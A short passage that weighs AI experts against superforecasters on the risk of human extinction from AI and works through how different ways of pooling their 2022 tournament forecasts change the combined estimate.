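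The critic's point about fields is sound, but it applies to safety researchers too, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions or the arrival of human-level AI. The argument about a new species is harder to use as a reason to distrust superforecasters, because it assumes the view they reject. Only people who already accept that view will count the rejection as a mistake. Amodei found the same circularity in Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2013.

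The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' poor results on AI should count. Its AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Someone who trusts both equally and averages the probabilities gets 1.7%. If the AI results were a single surprise, the experts' better benchmark forecasts favoured them by about 3 to 1. If skill at benchmarks carried over completely to extinction, the experts would deserve 75% of the weight, and the pooled forecast would be 2.3%. If the chance that it carried over were one in five, they would deserve 55%, and the forecast would be 1.8%. Averaging log-odds with equal weights would give 1.1%, so the choice of pooling method changes the forecast about as much as the experts' better record would if their skill carried over completely.
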